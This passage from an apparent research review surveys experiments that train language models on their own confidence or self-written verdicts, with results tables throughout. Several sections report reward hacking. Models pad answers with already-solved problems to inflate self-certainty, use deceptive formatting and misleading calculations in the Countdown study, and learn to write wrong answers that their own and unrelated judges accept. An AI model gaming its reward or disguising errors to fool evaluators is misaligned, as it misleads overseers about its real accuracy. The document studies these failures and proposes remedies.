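average log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n

The average log-probability per token is the logarithm of perplexity with the sign reversed, so using it as a reward favors only low perplexity. A summed log-probability favors short answers, but the average has the opposite weakness, because padding can raise it. If a 100-token answer averages −0.30 and the model adds 100 repeated tokens at −0.01 each, the average rises to about −0.16.

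Two other rewards use the probabilities of all the tokens the model could have written at each step. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are:

entropy = −sum of p(token) × log p(token)

The reward is the average entropy over all steps with the sign reversed, so it is highest when the model has only one plausible token at each step. Self-certainty measures how far the probabilities are from uniform. For a vocabulary of V tokens,

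self-certainty = −(1/V) × sum of log(V × p(token))

again averaged over all steps. The table compares the two for a single step with a vocabulary of four tokens.

| Token probabilities | Negative entropy | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −1.39 | 0 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | −0.94 | 0.43 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.997, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | −0.02 | 3.80 |

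Negative entropy can't exceed zero, but self-certainty keeps growing as the unlikely tokens become even less likely. A model can therefore keep raising its self-certainty long after it has assigned nearly all the probability to one token.

Majority agreement, the vote described earlier, rewards final answers instead of tokens.

Most of the experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several answers to a problem, and the size and direction of the update for each answer depend on

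advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Three answers with self-certainties of 10, 20 and 30 have advantages of −1, 0 and 1, and so do three answers with self-certainties of 20.0, 20.1 and 20.2. The update favors the most confident answer even if it is only slightly more confident than the others and every answer in the group is wrong.

### Early gains in mathematics and code

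In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) used self-certainty as the only reward. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems, with seven answers to each, and compared the result with GRPO training that rewarded either correct answers or agreement with the majority vote.

| Test | Before training | Correct answers | Majority votes | Self-certainty |
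|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.4% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval (predicting a program's output) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 29.9% | 41.6% |

Rewarding a model for self-certainty worked nearly as well in mathematics as rewarding it for correct answers, and worked better on code, although the training included no code. The model rewarded for self-certainty tended to explain its reasoning before writing a program. In one published example, the model rewarded for correct answers left the placeholder "YOUR CODE HERE" unchanged, so part of the difference on code may come from whether the models attempted the task.

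The advantage in programming didn't hold up well elsewhere. On LiveCodeBench, Qwen2.5-7B scored 19.0% after self-certainty training and 20.0% after training on correct answers, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 30.0% and 29.6%, respectively. The advantage also depended on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Without that penalty, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 8.1%, lower than before training.

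Other confidence rewards failed. When Zhao and colleagues rewarded the log-probability of the whole answer, Qwen2.5-3B's answers rapidly became shorter and less accurate. Rewarding average log-probability made Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers too long and less accurate. With negative entropy as the reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B ended up repeating a single character whatever the prompt. Qwen2.5-3B at first did as well with negative entropy as with self-certainty, then steadily declined.

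The model in training also learned to exploit self-certainty when a frozen copy of the starting model measured it. After about 100 updates, it began adding a second, already solved problem to its answer, which raised the score while accuracy collapsed. This didn't happen when the model's current version measured self-certainty, and Zhao and colleagues concluded that updating the measuring model during training prevents such exploitation.

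However, their main runs on the two smaller models lasted only 58 updates. Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, kept the same settings and trained Qwen2.5-3B for 300 updates. Accuracy rose sharply during the first pass through the problems but later fell under all three rewards, first with negative entropy, then with average log-probability, and last with self-certainty. By the end, the model trained on self-certainty was adding unrelated questions to its answers, much like the model that had exploited the frozen copy, so updating the measure had apparently only delayed the problem.

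Ghimire and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the rewards and accuracy during training, so a developer with no correct answers to check against could not have told from the reward that the model was getting worse.

### What the early gains consist of

*No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the three averaged rewards on more models. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 during training with self-certainty as the reward.

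| Model | Start | 20 updates | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 58.3% | 52.6% | 49.6% | 45.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.7% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 56.3% | 53.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 57.1% | 52.2% | 51.8% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Math | 53.2% | 63.0% | 64.6% | 65.6% | 67.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 63.6% | 62.1% | 59.1% | 53.4% | 49.6% |

Only the model with extensive earlier training in mathematics kept improving. The instruction-tuned model, already trained to follow requests, got worse from the start.

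Qwen2.5-3B's gain in the first 20 updates came from formatting. A solution counted as correct only if its final answer was in a box. Zhang and colleagues sorted the model's answers to about 500 problems by whether they were right and whether they used the required format.

| Updates | Right and in the required format | Right in any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

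The model solved two fewer problems after 20 updates than before, but scored higher because it had learned to box its answers. By 40 updates it had lost 30 correct solutions. (The paper's total for 40 updates is 235, but that appears to be the number of wrong answers, since the individual counts add up to 261 right ones.)

Training also helped Qwen3-1.7B by teaching it to stop. Before training, the model found the correct remainder in a polynomial division, −13x + 3, but kept questioning it until it ran out of space. After 40 updates with negative entropy as the reward, it solved the problem and stopped. After 80 updates, it correctly listed the terms to add, 5x + 7x − 12x − 8x − 5x, but gave the total as −5x instead of −13x.

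Limits on answer length may explain why training with negative entropy as the reward raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH500 from 59.1% to 78.8% but lowered it on problems from AIME 2025, a harder competition, from 50.0% to 30.8%. MATH500 answers could have at most 3,072 tokens and AIME answers 20,480. Shorter reasoning probably helped on MATH500, where longer answers would have been cut off, and hurt on AIME, where the limit allowed longer reasoning. The AIME percentages are consistent with 13 and 8 correct answers out of 26, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

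Zhang and colleagues attribute the later decline to a loss of words such as "but", "wait" and "check", which often introduce a correction or a recheck. Under self-certainty, the frequency of these words fell by more than a third in Qwen3-1.7B. But in Qwen3-4B their frequency barely changed between updates 20 and 40, while accuracy on MATH500 fell by five points, so the loss of these words can't fully explain the decline.

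They also argue that confidence rewards help models that start out uncertain. To test this, they mixed the weights of a base model with those of its instruction-tuned version. Mixtures with up to 15% of the tuned weights were more uncertain and improved with training, while a mixture with 20% hardly improved. But starting uncertainty doesn't predict how long the gains last. When He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on majority votes, it began with higher entropy than a related fine-tuned model, yet its rewards had almost stopped matching the correct answers by update 200. The fine-tuned model's rewards remained more than 80% accurate.

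### Five rewards on the same model

He et al. ran the broadest comparison. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts at each problem. At first, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote worked at least as well as rewarding correct answers. As training continued, the model's attempts agreed with one another more often, but the majority answer was right less often and test accuracy fell.

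The researchers tried to prevent this by varying the sampling temperature, the size of each update batch, the drift penalty and the number of attempts per problem. Nearly all settings eventually led to a decline under all five rewards. Even when they combined the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the problems.

| Reward | How training failed |
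|---|---|
| Self-certainty, majority agreement | Slow decline, without collapse in the first pass |
| Sequence probability | Very short answers |
| Average log-probability, negative entropy | Repetitive text |

The formulas predict both the short answers and the repetition. Zhao and colleagues saw the same two problems in other models, so a quirk of Qwen3-1.7B is unlikely to be the cause. Majority agreement avoids both problems because it ignores wording. Its slower failure is closer to what the theorem about majority votes predicts.

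To study individual problems, He and colleagues trained the same model separately on each of 25 problems from MATH500, for 100 rounds each, with average log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, training made the model more confident but didn't change whether its default answer, the one it gives under greedy decoding, was right. Of the other three answers, two went from wrong to right and one went from right to wrong.

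In the two corrected cases, the model's default answer was wrong at first, but the attempt with the highest reward was usually right from early on. Training made a correct solution that the model already rated highly its default. In the case that got worse, the attempt with the highest reward alternated between right and wrong. These results fit the theory of sharpening and show that sharpening seldom changes whether an answer is correct.

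### Small datasets and wrong majorities

Training was much more stable on small sets of problems. He et al. trained on between 32 and 16,384 problems for 600 updates, with majority agreement as the reward. Runs with 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, while those with 512 or more collapsed. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same in all three repetitions. Training on the 40 problems of one competition test also remained stable, and it improved accuracy on that test and on another.

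The researchers' explanation is that a model can memorize its answers to 32 problems with small, local changes to its weights. In support of this, the KL divergence from the starting model was about twice as large after training on 512 problems as after training on 32.

"Safe" here means that the model keeps its general ability, even if it learns wrong answers. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems chosen because the most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. After 100 updates, the majority answer was wrong on every training problem, and the model's attempts increasingly agreed on these wrong answers. Accuracy on two separate tests still improved.

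Those gains can't have come from learning the right solutions to the training problems. Better formatting or more decisive answers could explain them, as with the early gains of Qwen2.5-3B, though He and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of formatting here. After they trained the model on single problems it got wrong, it similarly solved two other problems it had previously missed. But these two had also gone from wrong to right in the earlier runs, so they were already known to respond well to sharpening.

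### When confidence rises and accuracy falls to zero

The most extreme failure appears in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for self-certainty and tracked its accuracy on separate mathematics problems. Between updates 30 and 80, self-certainty rose from 55.0 to 61.5 while accuracy fell from 73.4% to zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's accuracy also fell to zero. But the outcome varies between runs. In another comparison, accuracy under self-certainty training peaked at 69.7% and ended at 62.7%.

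In one example, the model had to add up the proper divisors of 284 (the divisors smaller than 284), then do the same with the result. An early version of the model did this correctly. The final version calculated that 284 / 2 = 142 but left 142 off its list of divisors, checked the list repeatedly without noticing, and got the answer wrong. The wrong solution had a self-certainty of 101.6, compared with 93.7 for the earlier, correct one.

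Lu and colleagues also construct a mathematical example in which accuracy must rise and then fall. A model can give three answers. It writes one wrong answer with low confidence, the correct answer with more, and another wrong answer with the most. Before rescaling, each unit of training multiplies the correct answer's weight by e (about 2.7) and the confident wrong answer's weight by e² (about 7.4).

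| Units of training | Hesitant wrong answer | Correct answer | Confident wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 6 | Less than 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |

The winning answer started with a probability of only 0.01. Self-certainty training can therefore promote an answer the model almost never gave, not just strengthen its usual one, if the accompanying text is confident enough. The example leaves out the drift penalty, which would slow this down or stop it.

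### Attempts to prevent the collapse

An average can hide weak spots, since very high certainty about some tokens can outweigh doubt about others. The remedy that Lu and colleagues propose is to compare answers at several levels of certainty:

1. The software ranks each answer's tokens by self-certainty and takes the averages of ten groups of 100 tokens, spread from the most certain to the least. It leaves out answers of fewer than 550 tokens.
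2. One answer beats another if its average is higher in at least eight of the ten groups.
3. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it beats at least three quarters of the other answers to the same problem, and 0 otherwise.
4. If all the rewards for a problem are equal, the software skips that problem.

The table gives average accuracy on 12 sets of mathematics and science problems. The selective method's figures are for the end of training. For the other two methods, the figures are for the best version from each run, which the researchers chose with the help of correct answers.

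| Model | Before training | Self-certainty | Selective method | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 24.9% | 26.2% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 34.5% | 39.2% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.5% | 45.3% | 43.8% |

The selective method beat ordinary self-certainty for all three models, even though the comparison favored self-certainty. Simpler changes didn't work as well. With a reward of 1 for the two most confident answers in each group, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy peaked at 75.9% and ended at 6.1%. Randomly discarding 10% of the answers left accuracy at zero. Each of these variants had only one run.

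The selective method still doesn't check correctness, so a wrong answer can win every comparison if the model is confident throughout it. Accuracy on the training problems also fell from 75.2% midway to 71.1% at the end. Those runs lasted 115 updates, while the steadiest run by He and colleagues took about 1,000 to collapse, so it isn't clear whether the method prevents the decline or postpones it.

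Other experiments combine self-certainty with outside information. Ghimire and colleagues added scores from a separate model that checks each step of a solution, and report average accuracy about 34% higher than with self-certainty alone. When trained on only the checker's scores, the model stopped boxing its answers, so self-certainty seems to have helped mainly with format. Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty as a warm-up. Qwen2.5-3B reached 67.2% on MATH500 after one training pass with self-certainty and then one with correct answers, compared with 64.4% after two passes with correct answers.

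### Would larger models do better?

Most of the models in these experiments have between 1 and 4 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. Their early gains came partly from fixing basic faults. For instance, Qwen2.5-1.5B initially answered many chat prompts with repetitive nonsense. A model that already follows instructions has less to gain from such fixes, as the decline of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct suggests.

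Larger models might also take longer to collapse. He et al. trained seven models on majority votes, with settings chosen to speed up the collapse, and found that it took between 14 and 195 updates for fewer than 1% of the rewards to be accurate. Models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers, so resistance to collapse seems to depend on what a model already knows.

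Larger models aren't necessarily more resistant. Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 updates, well before the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. Zhao and colleagues improved Qwen2.5-14B from 67.4% to 77.0% on MATH500, slightly more than training with correct answers did. But that run had only 117 updates, and they had lowered the learning rate for their larger models after the original settings caused a collapse. A lower rate makes each update smaller, so a longer run might still end in decline.

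Nearly all the training problems also came from mathematics, where a model can often reach the same answer in several ways. The experiments therefore give little evidence about factual questions, on which larger models can also be confidently wrong.

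## Training experiments that reward a model's own written verdicts

Unlike a confidence reward, a written verdict might catch a wrong answer to which the model assigns high probability, because the judge can check the answer step by step. Several groups have trained models on their own verdicts and reported gains, most convincingly on problems that are easier to check than to solve. But in the most detailed audit of such training, a model learned to write wrong answers that its judge accepted, while its accuracy stayed the same.

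### The original self-rewarding experiment

Yuan and colleagues had Llama 2 70B score its own answers on a five-point scale, then trained it on preference pairs built from those scores. They count the initial fine-tuning on human examples as the first of three rounds, so the table covers two rounds of self-rewarding.

| Model | Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | Average answer length | Agreement with human rankings |
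|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning on human examples | 9.9% | 1,092 characters | 78.7% |
| After one round of self-rewarding | 15.4% | 1,552 | 80.4% |
| After two rounds | 20.4% | 2,552 | 81.7% |

GPT-4 picked the winners, and judges tend to favor long answers. The model's answers more than doubled in length, so length may account for some of the rise, as the researchers acknowledge. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written each answer, and the later models again did better. This check is useful, but people can favor length too.

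The training also relied on an outside judge. Every 200 updates, Claude 2 compared the model's new answers with its previous ones, and the researchers used the results to decide when to stop. They could therefore end a round before it did much damage.

The model gained less in reasoning than in other areas. Its MT-Bench score for mathematics, code and reasoning rose from 3.83 to 4.17 out of 10, while its score for writing and other subjects rose from 8.55 to 9.10. Its accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on grade-school mathematics and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a set of factual questions. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the training mainly helps a model use what it already knows, which fits the theory of sharpening.

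The judge's agreement with human rankings improved, but people had written the ranked answers, so this doesn't show that the model became better at judging its own answers. The researchers also left open whether more rounds of training would lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better.

### Training the judge as well

In the original method, judging improves only as a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) trains it directly. Llama 3 8B writes 11 verdicts on each of its answers, then compares pairs of verdicts on the same answer and picks the better one. The best and worst verdicts form a preference pair for DPO. To limit length, the method uses the shortest answer among those scoring near the top as the preferred answer, and the longest among those scoring near the bottom as the rejected one.

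After four rounds, the model's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo had risen from 22.9% to 39.4%, again with GPT-4 as the outside judge. Its answers stayed at about 2,000 characters, so length doesn't explain the gain. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same limit on length reached 35.5%, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the extra practice in judging.

The practice also made the judge more generous. When two verdicts gave different scores, the model at first picked the one giving the higher score 63% of the time, and one round later 98% of the time. After two rounds, its average score for a fixed set of answers had risen from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. When scores cluster near the maximum, it is harder to tell a good answer from a better one. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds.

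### Discounting preferences that change between rounds

Weaker models can get worse under self-rewarding. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, tried it on versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3 with about 7 billion parameters. Performance fell in the first round when the models wrote verdicts, so the main experiments replaced the verdict with a score calculated from probabilities:

score = log π(answer) − log π₀(answer)

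An answer scores well if training has already made it more likely under the current model, π, than it was under the original model, π₀. Llama 2's average accuracy on five sets of questions fell from 49.4% to 48.0% after one round and to 40.1% after two. Llama 3's rose from 80.2% to 81.0% after one round, then fell to 80.7% after the second.

In the proposed remedy, the previous round's model ranks the same five answers. Consistency is the share of the ten possible pairs that both models put in the same order. If eight pairs match, training gives a weight of 0.8 to the current model's preference and 0.2 to the opposite preference. In practice, the method uses one average weight for all prompts.

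Without the remedy, successive Llama 3 models agreed on 39% and then 46% of pairs, below the 50% that random rankings would give. Much of the training data was therefore close to noise. With the remedy, agreement ended at 50.5% for Llama 2 and 83.4% for Llama 3. But successive models can agree and both be wrong, and even the improved rankings were right no more than 70% of the time.

### Puzzles, integrals and tested code

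Self-judging should work best when an answer is easier to check than to find. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) tested self-judging on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, in *Self Rewarding Self Improving* (also known as RLSR). Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answers, and a frozen copy marked them correct or incorrect. The judge saw only the final expression, so a persuasive explanation couldn't sway it.

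Three of the four judging prompts still failed. The model in training learned to use deceptive formatting and misleading calculations to get wrong answers accepted, so its reward rose above its true success rate. With the most explicit prompt, the model improved by about 20%, roughly as much as when a program checked its answers. The researchers had revised this prompt to reduce false acceptances, so they used knowledge of which answers were wrong to improve the judge, though not to compute the reward.

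Integrals are also usually easier to check, by differentiating, than to find. After training on 9,000 generated problems, the model scored 43% on the qualifying exam for the 2025 MIT Integration Bee. That was 8% better than before training and just above GPT-4o's 42%, though the exam has only 20 problems.

In a test on easier integrals, the judge accepted about 10% of incorrect answers. This share rose slowly during training, but the model kept improving. Imperfect verdicts are still useful as long as correct answers receive the reward more often than wrong ones.

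Software can also decide which answers are correct and leave only finer distinctions to the model. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), programming agents compare only solutions that have passed every test and pick the one that shows better debugging and editing, so a bad verdict can reward clumsy work but not code that fails the tests. Late in training, the agents' agreement with Kimi K2.5, an outside judge, fell somewhat, but they continued to improve.

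### Higher acceptance with the same accuracy

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Chenyu Zhou trained Qwen3 models without such safeguards on grade-school math problems from GSM8K. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and scored them from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answer. Answers scoring 0.5 or higher counted as accepted, and an accepted and a rejected answer to the same problem formed a DPO pair.

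After two rounds of training, a program checked the model's answers to 1,319 separate problems. Over three runs with Qwen3-4B, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to an average of 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge-truth gap, which is the difference between these two rates, therefore grew from 50.7 percentage points to about 73.5. More than half of the final gap existed before training, when the judge accepted 65% of wrong answers. In longer runs of five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy showed no reliable change.

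Accuracy was low because Zhou deliberately restricted the model's reasoning by requiring a fixed reply format and switching off its thinking mode. When the same model, Qwen3-4B, worked the problems out as a judge, it solved about 93% of them.

Zhou had the original judge assess wrong answers from before and after training to find out whether the answers or the judge had changed. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion-parameter one. The number of wrong answers barely changed, so training had made wrong answers more acceptable to the same judge. The accepted answers from after training were shorter on average than those from before and looked well organized, but they contained arithmetic errors.

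A control experiment kept the training method, DPO, but replaced the judge's verdicts with a check against the correct answer. Accuracy rose by 3 points, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the true accuracy changed by less than 1 point. In the same comparison, training on the judge's verdicts raised the acceptance rate by 14 points and left accuracy flat. The inflated acceptance rate therefore came from the reward rather than DPO itself.

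### How large the gap can become

The size of the gap depends on how often the model is wrong. Let a be its accuracy, f the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m the share of correct answers it rejects. Then

acceptance rate = a × (1 − m) + (1 − a) × f

and subtracting accuracy gives

judge-truth gap = (1 − a) × f − a × m

Before training, Qwen3-4B had an accuracy (a) of 0.209, accepted 0.651 of wrong answers (f) and rejected 0.036 of correct ones (m). The gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or about 0.507. The gap can't exceed 1 − a, because f can't exceed 1 and m can't be negative.

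| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, restricted reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, restricted reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics, full reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 |

The bound always holds when accuracy and the gap are measured at the same time, because a judge can't accept more than 100% of answers. Zhou describes the bound as falsifiable, but that is true only when it is calculated from accuracy before training, as in the table. Training could then lower accuracy and push the gap past that limit. The more informative result is how close the gap came to the limit when the model was often wrong.

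The risk that a model learns to disguise its errors depends on how hard the problems are for it, because a model that is usually right has few errors to disguise. Even a leading model would have low accuracy on problems at the edge of its ability, where developers would most like to use its verdicts in place of missing answer keys.

### Errors that also fool unrelated judges

Judges that were not used in training also accepted the trained model's wrong answers as correct. The table shows the share of Qwen3-4B's wrong answers that each judge accepted in the run with the smallest effect.

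| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

A panel of judges gave little protection because the three judges tended to miss the same errors (bottom row). If their mistakes had been independent, all three would have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers after training (0.906 × 0.918 × 0.568). All three accepted 55%, and the average over three runs was 65%.

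When Zhou rewarded only answers that all three judges on the panel accepted, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a Qwen3-14B judge that hadn't contributed to the reward rose from 56% to 85%. Accuracy again stayed the same.

These results count against self-recognition as the main cause. Self-recognition should not lead Gemma to favor Qwen's answers, and a fixed bonus for a model's own text would cancel out when all the competing answers come from the same model. A tendency to favor plausible answers, shared by several models, fits the results better.

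It may not be the whole explanation, though, because the errors transferred unevenly. One way to compare judges with different starting points is

fooled fraction = (new acceptance rate − old acceptance rate) / (1 − old acceptance rate)

where both rates cover only wrong answers. The fooled fraction is 0.73 for Qwen3-4B, 0.65 for Gemma and 0.17 for Llama. Some of what the model learned may therefore exploit weaknesses that Qwen and Gemma share and Llama mostly lacks. The experiments also don't establish whether the accepted errors were more predictable to the judges or only more convincing in content.

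### Selection without training, and runs that stayed clean

A model can exploit a judge even without training, by selecting outputs that look correct. In another of Zhou's experiments, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems, judged them, and submitted the one it rated highest. As the number of candidates rose from one to 16, the judge-truth gap for the chosen programs grew from 20 to 59 points, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

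The judge's instructions mattered as much as its ability. Llama 3.1 8B judged the same programs under strict and lenient instructions. The gap was −11 points under the strict instructions, which led it to reject too many programs, and 72 points under the lenient ones, so neither gap is a good measure of the programs' quality.

Zhou also repeated the training with Gemma 3 12B as both writer and judge. In three of five runs, acceptance rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy did not change significantly from about 24%. In the other two runs, acceptance fell to 60% and 64%. All five runs used the same training setup and differed only in their random choices, so self-judged training doesn't always lead to reward hacking. A single run without reward hacking is therefore weak evidence that a setup is safe.

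In the hacked runs, the judge accepted more wrong answers than in the clean runs, and more outputs hit the length limit (40% to 44%, compared with 14% before training). A developer without correct answers could monitor only how many outputs hit the limit.

### Making the judge answer first

As a remedy, Zhou proposes making the judge write its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the problem and reject an answer when unsure. It accepted just 1.2% when it first had to write "My answer:" and could accept only a match, even though the proposed answer was visible in both cases. Hiding the proposed answer worked about as well, and the judge then accepted 97% of correct answers.

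Zhou attributes the difference to anchoring, in which the proposed answer pulls the judge toward agreement. The judge may instead have skipped the calculation until the format forced it to produce a result. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but the remedy works under both.

If the judge's answer doesn't depend on the proposed one, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. On problems the model got wrong, therefore,

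share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − judge's accuracy

At 93% accuracy, the limit is 7%. The 71.9% is far above it, so the judge in that test can't have been working independently.

When Zhou used the judge's independent solutions as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. This prevented inflation, but the model's own accuracy in mathematics stayed roughly flat.

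The judge must also be able to solve the problem. On the programming task, answering first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 points to 23 but increased it for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge from 59 to 64, because that judge's own solutions were mostly wrong. The method also needs answers that software can match exactly, such as numbers, so it doesn't work for essays, since two good essays on the same subject won't match.

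A model's verdicts are less useful as a reward when it reasons equally well as writer and judge. In the mathematics experiment, the judge could work out problems that the writer had to answer in a restrictive format, so the two made different mistakes. In ordinary self-rewarding training, a model that makes a consistent mistake as the writer will probably repeat it as the judge. The reward would then measure little more than agreement between two attempts and, like a majority vote, would reinforce consistent mistakes.

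### Does a stronger judge slow the hacking?

Developers might hope to avoid judge hacking by using a judge much stronger than the policy. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether hacking depends on the judge's lead over the policy or only on the judge's own ability. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K with frozen judges from several families. The judges answered only yes or no, and the reward came from the probabilities of those two replies.

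Wang measured judging ability by AUC, the probability that a judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the results for the smaller policy. The fooled fraction is defined as before.

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 0.98 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.759 | 43% → 99% | 0.99 |
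| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 0.83 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.829 | 27% → 89% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 28% → 76% | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 0.37 |

Better judges were generally harder to fool, with AUC correlating at −0.69 with the fooled fraction across all 12 combinations of policy and judge. In one comparison chosen in advance, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had a larger lead in ability over the small policy than the 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger policy. If a larger lead protected a judge, the 3-billion-parameter judge should have lasted at least as long, but training fooled it 3.5 times sooner. However, 12 combinations are too few to separate the effect of a judge's ability from that of its lead statistically, and only one judge was smaller than its policy.

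One of the answers that fooled the strongest judge was to a problem about pictures drawn by three children. The policy correctly calculated that the children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A judge that checked each line separately would find almost nothing wrong.

No combination of policy and judge raised average accuracy on separate problems by more than 4 points at any stage, and weak judges lowered it. With the OLMo-2 1B judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so that policy failed to improve under the judges because of the reward. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even when correct answers were rewarded, so Wang could not attribute its flat accuracy to the judges.

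### Arguments without a single right answer

Self-judging is most attractive for tasks that have no answer key. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) trained Gemma 4 4B to argue about 156 moral dilemmas drawn from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of one ethical theory. It then compared all 28 pairs in both orders, and a pair counted as a tie if the verdict changed with the order. The judge was always the current version of the model, so its standards could change during training.

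Training most strongly rewarded words such as "must" and "should", and the model came to use them more often. The model hedged less and reached firmer verdicts. On a separate set of ambiguous moral choices, the share of verdicts that changed when the options swapped places fell from 14.3% to 6.6%.

The model's verdicts became firmer but not better. Its accuracy at matching fables with their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%, and it accepted a user's questionable framing of a problem in 7.5% of cases, up from 5.2%. Its tendency to side with whoever was telling the story barely changed.

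Before training, the judge agreed with people on 78.5% of the human-rated pairs of arguments for which it gave the same verdict in both orders. After training, its agreement on such pairs held up, but the share of pairs on which it gave no consistent verdict rose from 33.5% to 47.3%. Evidently, a judge can agree with people about which arguments are better and still train a model to imitate the sound of a good argument. This probably happened here because certain phrases were an easy way to score well.

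### Self-judging compared with judging by another model

A clean test of self-preference in training would train the same policy twice, once with itself as the judge and once with an unrelated model of equal accuracy, and compare the results. No published experiment appears to have done this. Several come close, but in each the judges differ in some other way.

Zhou trained Qwen3-4B with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge and found a final gap of 40 points, compared with about 61 when Qwen judged itself. But Llama was stricter from the start, accepting 48% of wrong answers while Qwen accepted 65%. This difference in strictness could explain some or all of the smaller gap.

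Three judges in Wang's table had roughly equal accuracy, with AUCs between 0.829 and 0.844. Their fooled fractions were 0.82 for the Qwen judge, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo-2. The Qwen judge came from the same family as the policy, and its score fell between the other two, so there is no sign that it was more easily fooled by text from a related model. But it was a larger model than the policy, so this comparison does not test a model judging its own outputs.

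Other comparisons have mixed results. In the first round of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, self-judging produced a win rate of 27.9%, compared with 24.6% for a separate reward model with 34 billion parameters, perhaps because the larger model gave higher scores to long answers.

The choice of judge may matter less when the judge can see a reference solution. *DRT* (2026) repeated its training with judges from different families, all of which could see reference reasoning, and the resulting models had similar accuracy. These judges' rewards correlated at about 0.94 with those of the original Qwen judge.

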